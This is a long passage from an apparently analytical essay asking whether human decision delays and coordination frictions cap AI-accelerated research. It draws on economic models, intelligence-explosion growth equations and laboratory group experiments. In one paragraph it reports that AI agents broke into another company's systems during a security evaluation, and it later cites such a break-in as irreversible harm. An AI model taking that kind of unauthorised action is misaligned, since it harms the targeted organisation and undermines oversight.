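The rule makes a large difference even without such bargaining. If each leader has a 95% chance of accepting the format on its merits, the chance that all 20 accept is only 36%, but the chance that at least 16 accept is over 99%. Buchanan and Tullock's *The Costs of Decision-Making* gives a real example of the weaker requirement. In some American towns, a property owner who wants a zoning exception needs four-fifths of the neighbouring owners to consent, or at least not to object.

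Suppose a share s of members must agree to a decision, the harm to outvoted members is equivalent to 90(1 − s) working days, and reaching agreement takes 10s/(1 − s) working days. The total is lowest when two-thirds must agree. If faster research doubles the value of the time lost in reaching agreement, the best share falls to about 53%. If it also doubles the harm to outvoted members, the best share stays at two-thirds. Faster research is therefore a reason to require fewer consents only if the value of the time lost grows proportionally more than the harm to outvoted members.

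A single decision-maker needs the least time and effort to reach a decision. Buchanan and Tullock accept that dictatorships are efficient in this sense, but point out that a reasonable person would reject one if its decisions might hurt her. They also think that different decisions need different rules. For example, an institute might let one manager choose its room-booking software but require near-unanimous agreement to take away a group's laboratory.

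Making each decision smaller can also reduce bargaining. Once two parties have made a first exchange, they have less left to fight over, so both have less reason to hold out. The group leaders could adopt the common format for one kind of experiment and then extend it to others.

Better ways of reaching agreement may not make decisions much faster. Buchanan and Tullock conclude in *The Rule of Unanimity* that if reaching a decision took almost no time or effort, a rational person would always want to require everyone's consent. An institute that finds it easier to consult people may consult more of them, much as firms in Becker and Murphy's model build larger teams when coordination becomes easier. The extra consent has some value, but decisions may take as long as before.

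### Waiting for the other side to give in

Sometimes everybody agrees that a change is needed and it still doesn't happen. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, explain how this can happen when a government has to close a budget deficit and each side waits for the other to accept the larger share of the cost. Economists call this a war of attrition, after a model of two animals fighting over a prize until one gives up.

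Suppose two departments keep incompatible databases, and one of them has to rewrite its software to match the other's. The department that does the rewriting ends up 60 working days worse off than the other. Each department also loses three working days for every week the databases stay incompatible. A department therefore has reason to hold out for another week if the chance that the other gives in during that week is more than 3/60, or 5%. Both departments can lose months this way even if they make the calculation correctly.

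The delay depends on neither side knowing how much the other suffers from waiting. If both knew which department suffered more, that department would expect to lose and would give in at once. As the weeks pass without a concession, each side learns that the other can bear more than it might have hoped. Eventually one side decides that its chance of winning no longer justifies waiting, and it gives in.

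Alesina and Drazen's main example is French politics in the 1920s. In autumn 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20% across the board. The Conservatives wanted higher indirect taxes and the Socialists wanted a tax on capital, so both opposed the plan. Eighteen months of inaction followed, during which inflation rose sharply and investors moved their money abroad. The prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, finally succeeded in 1926 with a programme much like the one he had put forward in 1924, so the delay had hardly improved the plan, though it had settled who would pay.

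In the model, splitting the burden equally ends the dispute immediately, because neither side gains anything by waiting. A director could therefore offer to pay for the rewriting out of central funds. Making the delay more painful also ends the dispute sooner, so measures that make a stalemate bearable can prolong it. For example, Alesina and Drazen expect countries that protect people against inflation to take longer to end it. Similarly, if an institute hires someone to convert files between the two databases, neither department might ever change its own.

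The effect of faster research on such a dispute is less clear. If each side lost six days for every week of waiting instead of three, and conceding still meant 60 days of rewriting, each would need a 10% chance of winning to hold out for another week, so the dispute would probably be shorter. But if the loss from conceding also doubled, the required chance would still be 5% and the dispute would last as many weeks as before.

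The model has some statistical support. In *Who Adjusts and When?*, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) find in a large sample of countries that governments are more likely to bring deficits and inflation under control during a crisis, soon after taking office, or when they have a large majority and face fewer constraints on the executive. That fits a struggle that ends when waiting does too much harm or one side becomes too weak to resist. Alesina and Drazen argue that such struggles can delay any efficient change with large effects on who gains and who loses, though national budgets are weak evidence of how long these disputes last in laboratories.

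### Voting against a change that would help most people

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show how a majority can reject a change that everyone knows would benefit a majority. This can happen simply because people don't know who the winners will be, even if no one is stubborn or afraid of risk.

Their example can be applied to an institute of 100 researchers. Forty of them already work in a field that would benefit from a reorganisation, and they would each gain 0.2 units. The other 60 work in a field that would shrink. Twenty of these would move successfully and also gain 0.2 each, while the remaining 40 would lose 0.2 each. In total, 60 people would gain and 40 would lose.

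If everyone knew whether they would gain or lose, the reorganisation would pass by 60 votes to 40. But the 60 people in the shrinking field don't know which 20 of them will gain and which 40 will lose. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2, an expected loss of about 0.067. All 60 therefore vote no, and the proposal fails by 60 votes to 40.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to accept a change that hurts most of them. In another of their examples, ten people are certain to gain 0.3 each. Of the other 90, 20 would gain 0.3 and 70 would lose 0.067, but nobody knows who, so each has a small expected gain of about 0.015. Everyone votes yes, and 70 people find themselves worse off. They can reverse the decision at the next vote. But if voters reject a change, nobody learns whether they would have gained, so they keep rejecting it. Over repeated votes,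 this difference favours the status quo.

Fernandez and Rodrik apply the argument to trade reform in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey. Business opposed opening the economy in each case, authoritarian governments opened it anyway, and business later became the reform's strongest defender.

Later papers differ on the extent of the bias. Ciccone (2004), in a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, notes that after a reform, people have an incentive to move into the activities that benefit from it. They may then vote to keep a reform that they would have rejected had they known at the start how it would affect them. This makes reversals less likely and so weakens the bias. Valderrama (2009), in *Political Risk Aversion*, finds a bias against innovation even when voters cannot reverse their decision.

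Rejecting the change protects the 40 who would have lost, but the 60 who would have won forgo more in total. The winners could promise to compensate the losers, but Fernandez and Rodrik note that the winners would form a majority afterwards and could break the promise, so the money would have to be committed in advance. A trial could also help if it showed individual researchers how they would fare. A trial that measured only the average gain would not help, since everyone in the example already knows it.

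Approvals can delay every research cycle, whereas votes on reform and struggles over who bears its burdens usually arise when an organisation tries to change how it works. But these disputes can keep a slow approval process in place. Suppose an institute wants to reduce five approvals to two. Three reviewers will lose their say, and each of the five can wait for others to give theirs up. Researchers who don't know whether their own projects would benefit may not support the change either. A company director can impose the change without a vote, but to know whether it is safe she has to ask what the extra reviews catch, which the reviewers themselves know best.

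## When a friction limits an accelerating process and when it only slows it

Suppose a research group spends 90 days of each cycle on work and 30 days waiting for managers to approve the next step. Better tools then make the work ten times as fast, but approval still takes 30 days. The cycle falls from 120 days to 39, so the group goes only about 3.1 times as fast. Even if the work took no time, the cycle would last 30 days, so the group could never go more than four times as fast as it did at first.

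### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists know this result as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors would speed up a program less than many people hoped. If a fraction p of the original time goes into work that becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. In this example p is 0.75. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a paper about problems that a computer has to solve one step at a time, describes such sequences of steps as a "hard upper bound" on the speed-up.

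| Speed of the work | Length of a cycle | Overall speed-up | Share of the cycle spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 120 days | 1 | 25% |
| 2 times | 75 days | 1.6 | 40% |
| 10 times | 39 days | 3.1 | 77% |
| 100 times | 30.9 days | 3.9 | 97% |
| Instant | 30 days | 4 | 100% |

Once tools have made the work ten times faster, improving them further adds little. Another tenfold gain raises the overall speed-up only from 3.1 times to 3.9 times, whereas halving the decision delay instead would raise it to 5 times.

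Some delays stay fixed in this way. The American drug regulator must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance. Forethought suggests that this rule may help explain why the committee did not meet to discuss Pfizer's Covid vaccine until almost a month after the company announced its trial results. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists several other approvals that take many months however fast the laboratory work is, including those for work with human subjects, animals, pathogens and protected genomic data.

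But the law only limits how many cycles a group can complete, and the group may be able to get more out of each one. Liang mentions Gustafson's law, a counterpoint from 1988 that people with faster computers can take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. The research group could likewise keep its 120-day cycle and do ten times as much work before each approval. If all of that work were useful, the group would progress ten times as fast without any change in how its managers behave. But often only some of it would be useful. A chemist who tests 1,000 compounds between meetings instead of 100 will probably learn more, but she is unlikely to learn ten times as much if the first 100 results would have led her to look elsewhere.

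The group could also run a second project while it waits for a decision on the first. This helps when the projects are independent, but not when each experiment depends on the previous decision. Decision delay therefore caps the pace of research only if both the delay and the amount of progress the group can make per cycle stay fixed.

### Progress that builds on earlier progress

The second condition fails when each cycle makes the next one more productive. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examines this case in AI systems that help to design their successors. He explains that much depends on the "generation time", the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop.

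Suppose the research work has become instant, so that a cycle consists only of the 30-day delay.

- If every cycle adds the same amount of progress, the group makes about 12 such additions a year and can never do better. This is a ceiling in the full sense.
- If every cycle adds 10% to whatever the group has already achieved, its capability grows about 3.2-fold each year and more than 100,000-fold in ten years. The delay caps the percentage growth rate, but the amount of progress made in a year has no maximum.
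- If the gains themselves increase, from 10% in the first cycle to 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, then 12 cycles multiply capability about 310 times. In this case, the growth rate has no maximum either.

A minimum generation time rules out a singularity, in the mathematical sense of a quantity that goes to infinity by a definite date. Only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains per cycle are. Ord proves that a singularity can happen only if the cycles shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time and the gains add up without limit.

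Ord illustrates this with an idea that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed after two years, and the researchers designing them are programs running on those same computers. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on, so that after four years there have been infinitely many. If a committee needs 30 days to approve each doubling, computers can never double in speed more than once every 30 days, but at that rate they would still become more than 4,000 times faster in a year.

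Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Some loops in AI research, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, take decades. Designing a better training process takes months, and rewriting the software around an existing model can take seconds. He expects the quick loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. His reasons are mostly technical, but a decision that people have to make in every loop would also keep generation times from approaching zero.

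He thinks research could plausibly grow exponentially at a human pace at first, then accelerate as AI shortens the loop, then settle into a much faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off as improvements run out. Delays in human decisions would mostly affect the third stage, by lowering its growth rate.

In an economic model described in *What if we could automate invention?*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, automating invention makes growth accelerate rapidly only if the automation is complete. If people still have to do some parts of the work, and those parts are important enough, growth stays steady. Approving the next step could be one of those parts. According to Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, how much AI can speed up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive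 it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Amdahl's law is an extreme case because it assumes that no amount of fast work can make up for the slow part.

### A drag in the growth equation

A friction that only divides the pace by a constant behaves quite differently. Economists often describe research that speeds up further research with the equation

dA/dt = kA^(1+e)

where A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the overall pace. If e is zero, technology grows exponentially. If e is above zero, it grows faster than that and passes every finite level by the time

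t = 1 / (e × k × A₀^e)

where A₀ is the starting level. This is the date of the "explosion". Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects technology to become infinite, since the equation must stop fitting reality before then. It may still fit well over a very large range of improvement.

Suppose A₀ is 1, e is 0.5, and k is 0.5 a year. The explosion then comes after four years. Friction that halves k, perhaps because half of everyone's time goes into meetings, postpones it to eight. Since k affects only the timing, no constant friction can prevent the explosion. But friction that made research 100 times slower would postpone it by nearly 400 years, which for most people alive today is practically the same as preventing it.

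The equation also treats progress as continuous, so it leaves out the minimum generation time that is central to Ord's argument. A model of this form can therefore show how much a drag slows progress, but not whether a fixed delay limits how fast progress can go.

### Research that people cannot split up

Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, questions another assumption of standard growth models in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He models parallelisability, which is how far research can be split into useful tasks done at the same time and then recombined. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice. But Trammell points out that a second research team that repeats the first team's work produces almost nothing of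 value.

In most models, extra researchers bring diminishing returns, but each doubling of their number still speeds up progress by the same proportion, so a large enough workforce could advance technology at any speed. In this tradition, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback loops in automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns.

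Trammell imagines a factory where robots make robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but they would have to build it first.

He therefore proposes that

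effective research input = the smaller of R and P

where R is the raw input, such as researchers and computing power, and P is the most that existing "parallelization technology" can put to use. Suppose a company can run a million AI researchers but can keep only 10,000 of them usefully busy. Another million would add nothing, while a better way of dividing the work that kept 20,000 busy would double the effective input. P depends on tools as well as on management. Trammell's examples include the factory simulator and Anthropic's "agent teams", which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

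Once AI has automated research, there are three possible cases.

- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as effective research input, the result of the standard models survives.
- If it improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research input, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

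Progress continues in all of these cases, and even in the third it may be much faster than it is today. P is a ceiling at any given moment, but research can raise it.

Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than P. If he is right, historical growth rates are weak evidence of how P would behave in a much larger workforce, but they can still be evidence against an explosion. His model predicts no explosion from software alone if AI algorithms have improved more slowly than the effort spent on them has grown, and leaves the question open if they have improved faster.

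Trammell expects automated researchers to be easier to coordinate than people. They can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, and presumably they will not leave to found a competitor. That could bring a large one-off rise in P. But today's AI systems also share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

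P reflects both the difficulty of coordination and a limit unrelated to people: some computations and experiments can't start until earlier ones finish. Evidence of a low P would therefore not show that organisational friction was responsible. Human approval would add steps to this sequence, but Trammell's argument is about what would remain once research no longer needed that approval.

He proposes measuring P by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem and comparing their progress over a fixed period. One candidate is training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Researchers could see when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools change when that happens. They would need to separate the limits of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements as the easy ones run out.

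The technology writer Ramez Naam is pessimistic about what such experiments will show. He writes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents help to solve many problems sooner, but that their benefit on harder problems often diminishes very quickly. He acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like. Even a favourable result on NanoGPT might not apply to other research, because a task with a single score is probably easier to divide among agents than a field where researchers disagree about what to measure.

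### Friction that rises with the pace

The frictions discussed so far have been fixed or constant in proportion. In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Anton Leicht argues that friction in AI development rises as progress speeds up, and that this could make progress "homeostatic", or self-regulating. Leicht gives three reasons.

The first of Leicht's three effects is strain inside AI companies. A successful product forces a laboratory to hire people for marketing, legal work and reliability, and then more people to manage them. This rapid growth can damage the culture that produced the research. Leicht regards this effect as the weakest of the three and doesn't try to estimate its size.

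The second is a shortage of chips. The number available in a given year depends mostly on investments made years earlier, so a company with a popular model has to take chips from research to serve its customers. If an AI system can work coherently for twice as long and people use it twice as much, it needs about four times the computing power. The shortage is mainly an equipment limit, although departments fighting over the chips may add some friction.

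Leicht's third reason is public backlash. The mechanisation of weaving came suddenly and led to violent uprisings, while the mechanisation of agriculture was slow enough for workers and institutions to adjust. If AI changes people's working lives within a few years, he expects voters to demand restrictions and politicians to enact them.

Events in the summer of 2026 offer some support for this. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a security evaluation. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how existing public anger about data centres then merged with alarm about uncontrolled AI agents. The speed of progress is only one possible cause of this reaction, because data centres and a break-in can upset people however fast AI is advancing. Backlash also slows research only when it leads to new rules, lost funding or a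 decision by companies to slow down, and the American president dismissed the alarm as a conspiracy.

Friction that rises with the pace of research doesn't automatically set a maximum. Suppose friction divides the speed-up that tools could deliver by the speed-up actually achieved, so a group going five times as fast loses four-fifths of what its tools could deliver. Tools that could make research 100 times as fast would then make it ten times as fast, and tools that could make it 10,000 times as fast would make it 100 times as fast. To hold research at one pace, as the comparison with body temperature suggests, friction would have to rise without limit as research approached that pace. A legal ban on going faster might have that effect, but crowded offices and overworked managers probably would not.

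Leicht considers several ways companies might escape these frictions. They could develop new systems without releasing them, which would avoid the backlash and the demand for chips, but he thinks investors would want to see results before paying for the next generation. He finds it more plausible that AI will help make chips or improve institutions, though he expects this to be hard and slow. He accepts that his argument may not persuade readers who already believe AI research can accelerate through software alone.

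Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, reaches a similar conclusion in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He agrees that AI is becoming central to AI research but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because adding agents and computing power to a problem also increases loss and repetition.

One of Lambert's reasons is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a single error score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, ideally without making the model worse at other things. This narrowness could slow automated research a great deal, but it is mostly a limit on what the agents can do, and better agents might remove it. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes a finding by the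 evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but only on well-specified tasks, the kind Lambert expects AI to handle well.

Lambert also relies on the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Lambert quotes a passage that supports this with patent records, in which patents per person peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have fallen since. The idea is more plausible than this evidence for it, which is weak because a patent on a new type of hairpin counts as much as one on the transistor.

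A model in *The Innovation-Complexity Trade-off* shows one way a friction could hold back an accelerating process. New technology makes people more productive, but it also needs more components that have to fit together precisely, which gives more chances for a flaw. If a product has 100 essential parts and each is sound 99% of the time, the product works 37% of the time. With 200 parts, it works only 13% of the time. Halving the failure rate of each part would bring the figure back to 37%, so engineers have to keep improving their methods just to stop reliability from falling as products gain parts.

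A complexity brake could prevent an explosion, which constant friction cannot do. The brake strengthens as technology advances, so in the growth equation k would fall as A rises. If k is proportional to A^(−d), the exponent on A drops from 1 + e to 1 + e − d. The explosion still happens, but later, if d is smaller than e. Growth is exponential if d equals e, and slower than exponential if d is larger. The brake can be modest and still prevent an explosion, but it must keep tightening at every stage.

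### The case for a large acceleration

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. World research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI contributes as much as people do, the combined total would therefore grow much faster, and they expect technological progress to speed up too.

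MacAskill and Moorhouse do not assume that people will speed up too. They compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They think AI advisers might help people make decisions, but not always enough for them to keep up. They also expect mathematics and computational biology to move faster than drug development or particle physics.

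This forecast of a century's progress in a decade requires research to go ten times as fast. If each cycle of 90 days' work and 30 days' delay achieved only as much as before, it would have to shrink from 120 days to 12, which is impossible while managers take 30 days over each decision. If the work went ten times faster but the delay stayed the same, a cycle would take 39 days and would have to achieve about 3.25 times as much as before. The forecast could therefore still be right despite considerable decision delay, but only if researchers got much more done between decisions or needed fewer of them.

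Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give a more detailed estimate for AI research. They discuss four "frictions", using the word more broadly than it is used for delays between people:

- Diminishing returns, including duplicated effort and difficulty in working in parallel
- Limited computing power and data
- Tasks that are hard to automate
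- Processes that take a long time, such as training runs that can last three months or more

The list does not include politics inside laboratories, disagreements between managers or waiting for approval. The nearest item is duplicated effort, which is a coordination problem. The paper also says that regulation could slow the use of advanced AI to develop other technologies, and it recommends rules that would deliberately slow automated AI research. It therefore treats human decisions mainly as something governments may need to protect, and hardly at all as an existing obstacle.

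Their main evidence concerns the returns to research effort, r. If research effort grows by 10% a year, software quality grows by r times 10% a year in the long run. When AI systems do all the research, better software also makes the research workforce larger or more capable. If r is above 1, this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if r is below 1, it gradually slows.

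Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three areas of AI research, and their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

Chan and colleagues turn these estimates into a forecast with the equation

dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

where A is software quality and c is a constant. A higher λ means that progress responds more strongly to extra researchers, and a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. The ratio λ/β is r, and the equation has the same form as the earlier one, with λ − β in place of e. Averaging across the three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress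 is ten times as fast after about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's rate takes about five weeks.

The average value of λ is suspiciously high. Ord explains that λ is normally 1 or less in the theory behind the equation, because researchers duplicate each other's work and need coordinating. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Halving both numbers would leave r unchanged, so progress would still accelerate, but it would take more than two and a half years to become ten times as fast. Coordination losses could therefore make progress accelerate more slowly than forecast without stopping the acceleration.

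The data reflect some organisational friction, because people in ordinary organisations did the research. A constant drag would be part of c and would not affect r, while friction that grew with the workforce would tend to lower λ. The data are much less informative about a fixed decision delay, because it would have taken up only a small part of each cycle at the historical pace of research. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data also can't show what happens with a vastly larger workforce, and that growth in computing power may have inflated the estimates of r.

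A fairly mild complexity brake could cancel the acceleration, because the difference between λ and β is only 0.39. The brake would have to reduce the pace by another 24% each time software quality doubled, on top of the growing difficulty that β already covers. There is no good evidence for or against an extra brake of that size.

A fixed delay would instead require each new system to be a larger improvement as the pace increased. At ten times today's pace, software quality would double about every two weeks. If a committee still took 30 days to approve each new system, every approved system would have to be about 4.6 times as good as the one before to sustain that pace. The forecast avoids this problem by assuming that AI has fully automated the research and people no longer approve each step, but people may continue to require approval.

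### Whether people will keep the decisions

Decision delay limits only the steps that wait for a decision, and competition may push people to make fewer decisions. This is probably the best reply to the claim that human organisations limit the pace of research.

Managers could speed up research considerably by giving up some decisions. Suppose the managers in the original example approve every tenth cycle instead of every cycle. With the work ten times faster, ten cycles take 90 days of work and one 30-day wait, the same total time as one cycle used to take. The group now goes ten times as fast, and the managers still make about three decisions a year, as they did before the new tools arrived. The approval wait still sets a ceiling, but that ceiling rises from four times the original pace to 40 times.

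A rival whose managers insist on approving every cycle would complete about nine cycles a year, compared with about 30 for the first group. If useful cycles were equally valuable to both, the first group could waste two out of three because nobody had checked its plans and still complete about 10 useful ones, slightly more than the rival. The rival could therefore fall behind even if its managers' judgement improved every decision.

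Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect such pressure. Automating AI research would offer a major competitive edge, and staff at leading AI companies already delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems. Managers may also delegate without deliberately choosing to. An overloaded manager, like the busy director in Aghion and Tirole's model, may approve whatever the AI systems propose.

The reply is weaker where someone outside the organisation makes the decision. A drug company can let software choose its compounds, but it cannot skip the regulator's review, even if a competitor is moving faster. Companies can lobby for quicker reviews or run trials in another country, though both take time. The argument from competitive delegation is therefore much stronger for software research, where few outside bodies have a veto, than for medicine.

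It also assumes that mistakes only waste time. A bad experiment on a small model may waste a few hours of computing, but an agent that breaks into another company's systems can cause harm that later good cycles can't undo. The company running the agent may then lose customers or face legal action. Chan and colleagues also warn that people who become less involved in research may lose the expertise they need to notice problems, which would make it hard to take decisions back later. A careful company might therefore keep a few approvals even if they slow it down considerably, especially if it has a comfortable lead.

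If people eventually stop directing research, Bostrom's claim about human timescales will be of very little use for judging how fast research can go. That will depend on how long people keep making the decisions, and under what pressure.

Laws could reduce the pressure to hand decisions to AI by requiring every competitor to leave the same decisions to people. Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, supports laws and norms that would keep people in practical control of AI development worldwide. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, along with tools for checking that companies and countries comply. They also warn that a government could misuse these powers to slow every company except a favourite. If the rule worked, a company would lose no ground to rivals by waiting for people to decide, and the delay could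 become a lasting limit on the speed of research and development. If one serious competitor could evade the rule, the others would again have a reason to hand over their decisions.

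## Laboratory experiments on groups of people and of AI agents

In models of coordination and politics, researchers assume that groups lose some of their potential output in working together, and calculate the consequences. In laboratory experiments, they can measure this "process loss" and look for its cause by changing one feature of the group at a time.

### Taking turns to speak

Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that an average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared real groups with people working alone. The experimenters pooled the ideas of the people who had worked alone and removed repeats before comparing the totals. The people working alone had more ideas in 18 experiments. The other four, all with groups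 of two, found no difference.

Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why. One possible reason was free riding, since people may make less effort when nobody can tell who contributed what. They gave 48 schoolboys 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. Groups of four produced an average of 24 ideas when they expected to be assessed jointly and 32 when they expected to be assessed individually. Four boys working alone produced a combined average of 65 and 84 under the same two conditions. Individual assessment raised output by about a third, while working alone multiplied it by more than two and a half. The boys working alone also had more good ideas.

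Fear of criticism did not explain the groups' lower output either. People working alone did have far fewer ideas when they believed that judges or fellow students would assess them. But when Diehl and Stroebe compared groups with individuals, the groups produced only 42% to 61% as many ideas, with or without this pressure.

The remaining explanation was "blocking", which means only one person in a group can speak at a time. To test it, Diehl and Stroebe put students in separate rooms with microphones and lights that showed when someone else was talking. Some had to wait until the lights were off to speak, as they would in a conversation, while others could ignore the lights. The topic was how to reduce unemployment.

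| Condition | Ideas from four people |
|---|---|
| Talking in one room | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing one another | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing one another | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | 102.7 |
| Working alone without lights | 106.0 |

Taking turns cut output by about half or more, even for people who could not hear what the others were saying. Each condition had only three groups of four, but the difference is very large. A later review, *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, also identifies blocking (having to wait for a turn to speak) as a major cause of lower output in groups.

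The groups had speaking time to spare, since talk filled only 73% of the 15 minutes in the ordinary group sessions. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx suggest in *Production blocking and idea generation* that the wait between having an idea and saying it interferes with thinking of the next one. If so, this loss comes from a coordination rule combined with limited human memory, and a research group could avoid much of it by asking everybody to write down ideas before the meeting. The group would still have to choose among the ideas, which these experiments did not test.

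### Information, trust and failing projects

Groups can also make poor choices because their members know different things. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student president. One candidate was the best on the full set of facts. When every member read all the facts, 83% of groups chose him. When each member read only some of his good points, fewer than a quarter did, although each group still had all the facts between them. Members mostly discussed the facts they all already knew.

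Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind, covering more than 3,000 groups. Groups whose information was split among members were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. For a research team, this could matter more than an extra hour of discussion, because choosing the wrong experiment may waste the eight weeks it takes to run.

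John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990) studied a different problem, in which everyone would gain from making an effort, but only if everyone else did too. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. A player's pay rose with the lowest number chosen in the group and fell with the player's own number. Each player earned $1.30 in a round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

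In every large group, the lowest number chosen fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there, while most pairs who kept the same partner reached 7. This is partly because a player's effort pays off only if everyone else also chooses 7, which is less likely in a larger group. If each of the other players has a 90% chance of choosing 7, the effort has a 90% chance of paying off in a pair but only a 23% chance in a group of 15, where all 14 others must choose 7. Researchers face much the same choice when they contribute to a shared database that is only as reliable as its most careless contributor.

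In Roberto Weber's (2006) experiments, groups that started with 12 members failed to coordinate, as earlier large groups had. But when he started with two people and slowly added newcomers who had seen how the group had played, some groups reached 12 members and kept up a high level of effort. Groups did not sustain that effort when the newcomers didn't know the history. So a large organisation can coordinate well, but it may have to grow more slowly than its budget permits. Firms can also use meetings and contracts, which Van Huyck and his colleagues did not allow in their experiments.

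Some losses in organisations come from individuals rather than groups. Barry Staw (1976) asked business students to divide a company's research and development money between two divisions. Some students first chose one division to receive $10 million, then learned how it had performed and divided another $20 million. Those whose own choice had gone badly gave the same division about $13 million on average. Students who had seen a good result or taken over from somebody else gave the previously chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million. The students worked alone, so this mistake can happen without meetings or office politics. It slows research by keeping money in a failing project, and a firm might reduce it by asking someone new to decide whether to continue.

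### Groups that do as well or better

*Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) found no significant difference in how long groups and individuals took to decide, contrary to the common belief that committees are slow. Princeton students did two tasks, both alone and in groups of five. In one, a computer drew coloured balls from an urn, and the students had to say when they thought the mix of colours had changed. In the other, they set interest rates for a simulated economy.

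The published version, *Are two heads better than one?* (2005), adds that the groups' decisions were better on average, whether they used majority rule or had to be unanimous. The groups did not simply follow their average or best member, so discussion seems to have helped.

In these experiments, Blinder and Morgan measured how slow a decision was by how much new data arrived before it, not by how many minutes the students talked. This measure is useful for research, where new data may mean another month of experiments. If a committee needs no more evidence than one person would, its extra delay is only the time it takes to meet and talk. But we can learn little from the result about how long that takes, and nothing about the weeks that a real committee may need to schedule a meeting.

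*Leadership in Groups*, a follow-up experiment by Blinder and Morgan, compared groups of four and eight. The larger groups did very slightly better, and groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one. *Committees versus individuals*, an experiment with students at the London School of Economics, also found that committees of five made better decisions than individuals. Majority voting accounted for part of the improvement, but members also gained from sharing information and seeing how the others voted. Unlike Stasser and Titus's groups, these students did not start with the crucial facts divided among them.

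*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) used a task closer to real work. Teams of up to 32 people sorted through messages and placed reports of damage on a shared map. The task simulated the volunteer effort to map damage from Typhoon Pablo, which struck the Philippines in 2012, according to iRevolutions' *How Can Digital Humanitarians Best Organize for Disaster Response?* (2016).

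People in larger teams each made less effort than people working alone, as the theory of free riding predicts. But they also collaborated more, and in the largest teams this more than made up for the lost effort, so those teams did better than the same number of people working separately. Mapping suits a large team because one member can map a flooded bridge while another maps a collapsed school, and they can correct each other's mistakes. This is good evidence against a general rule that output per person falls as teams grow, at least up to about 30 people.

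### Teams of AI agents on different tasks

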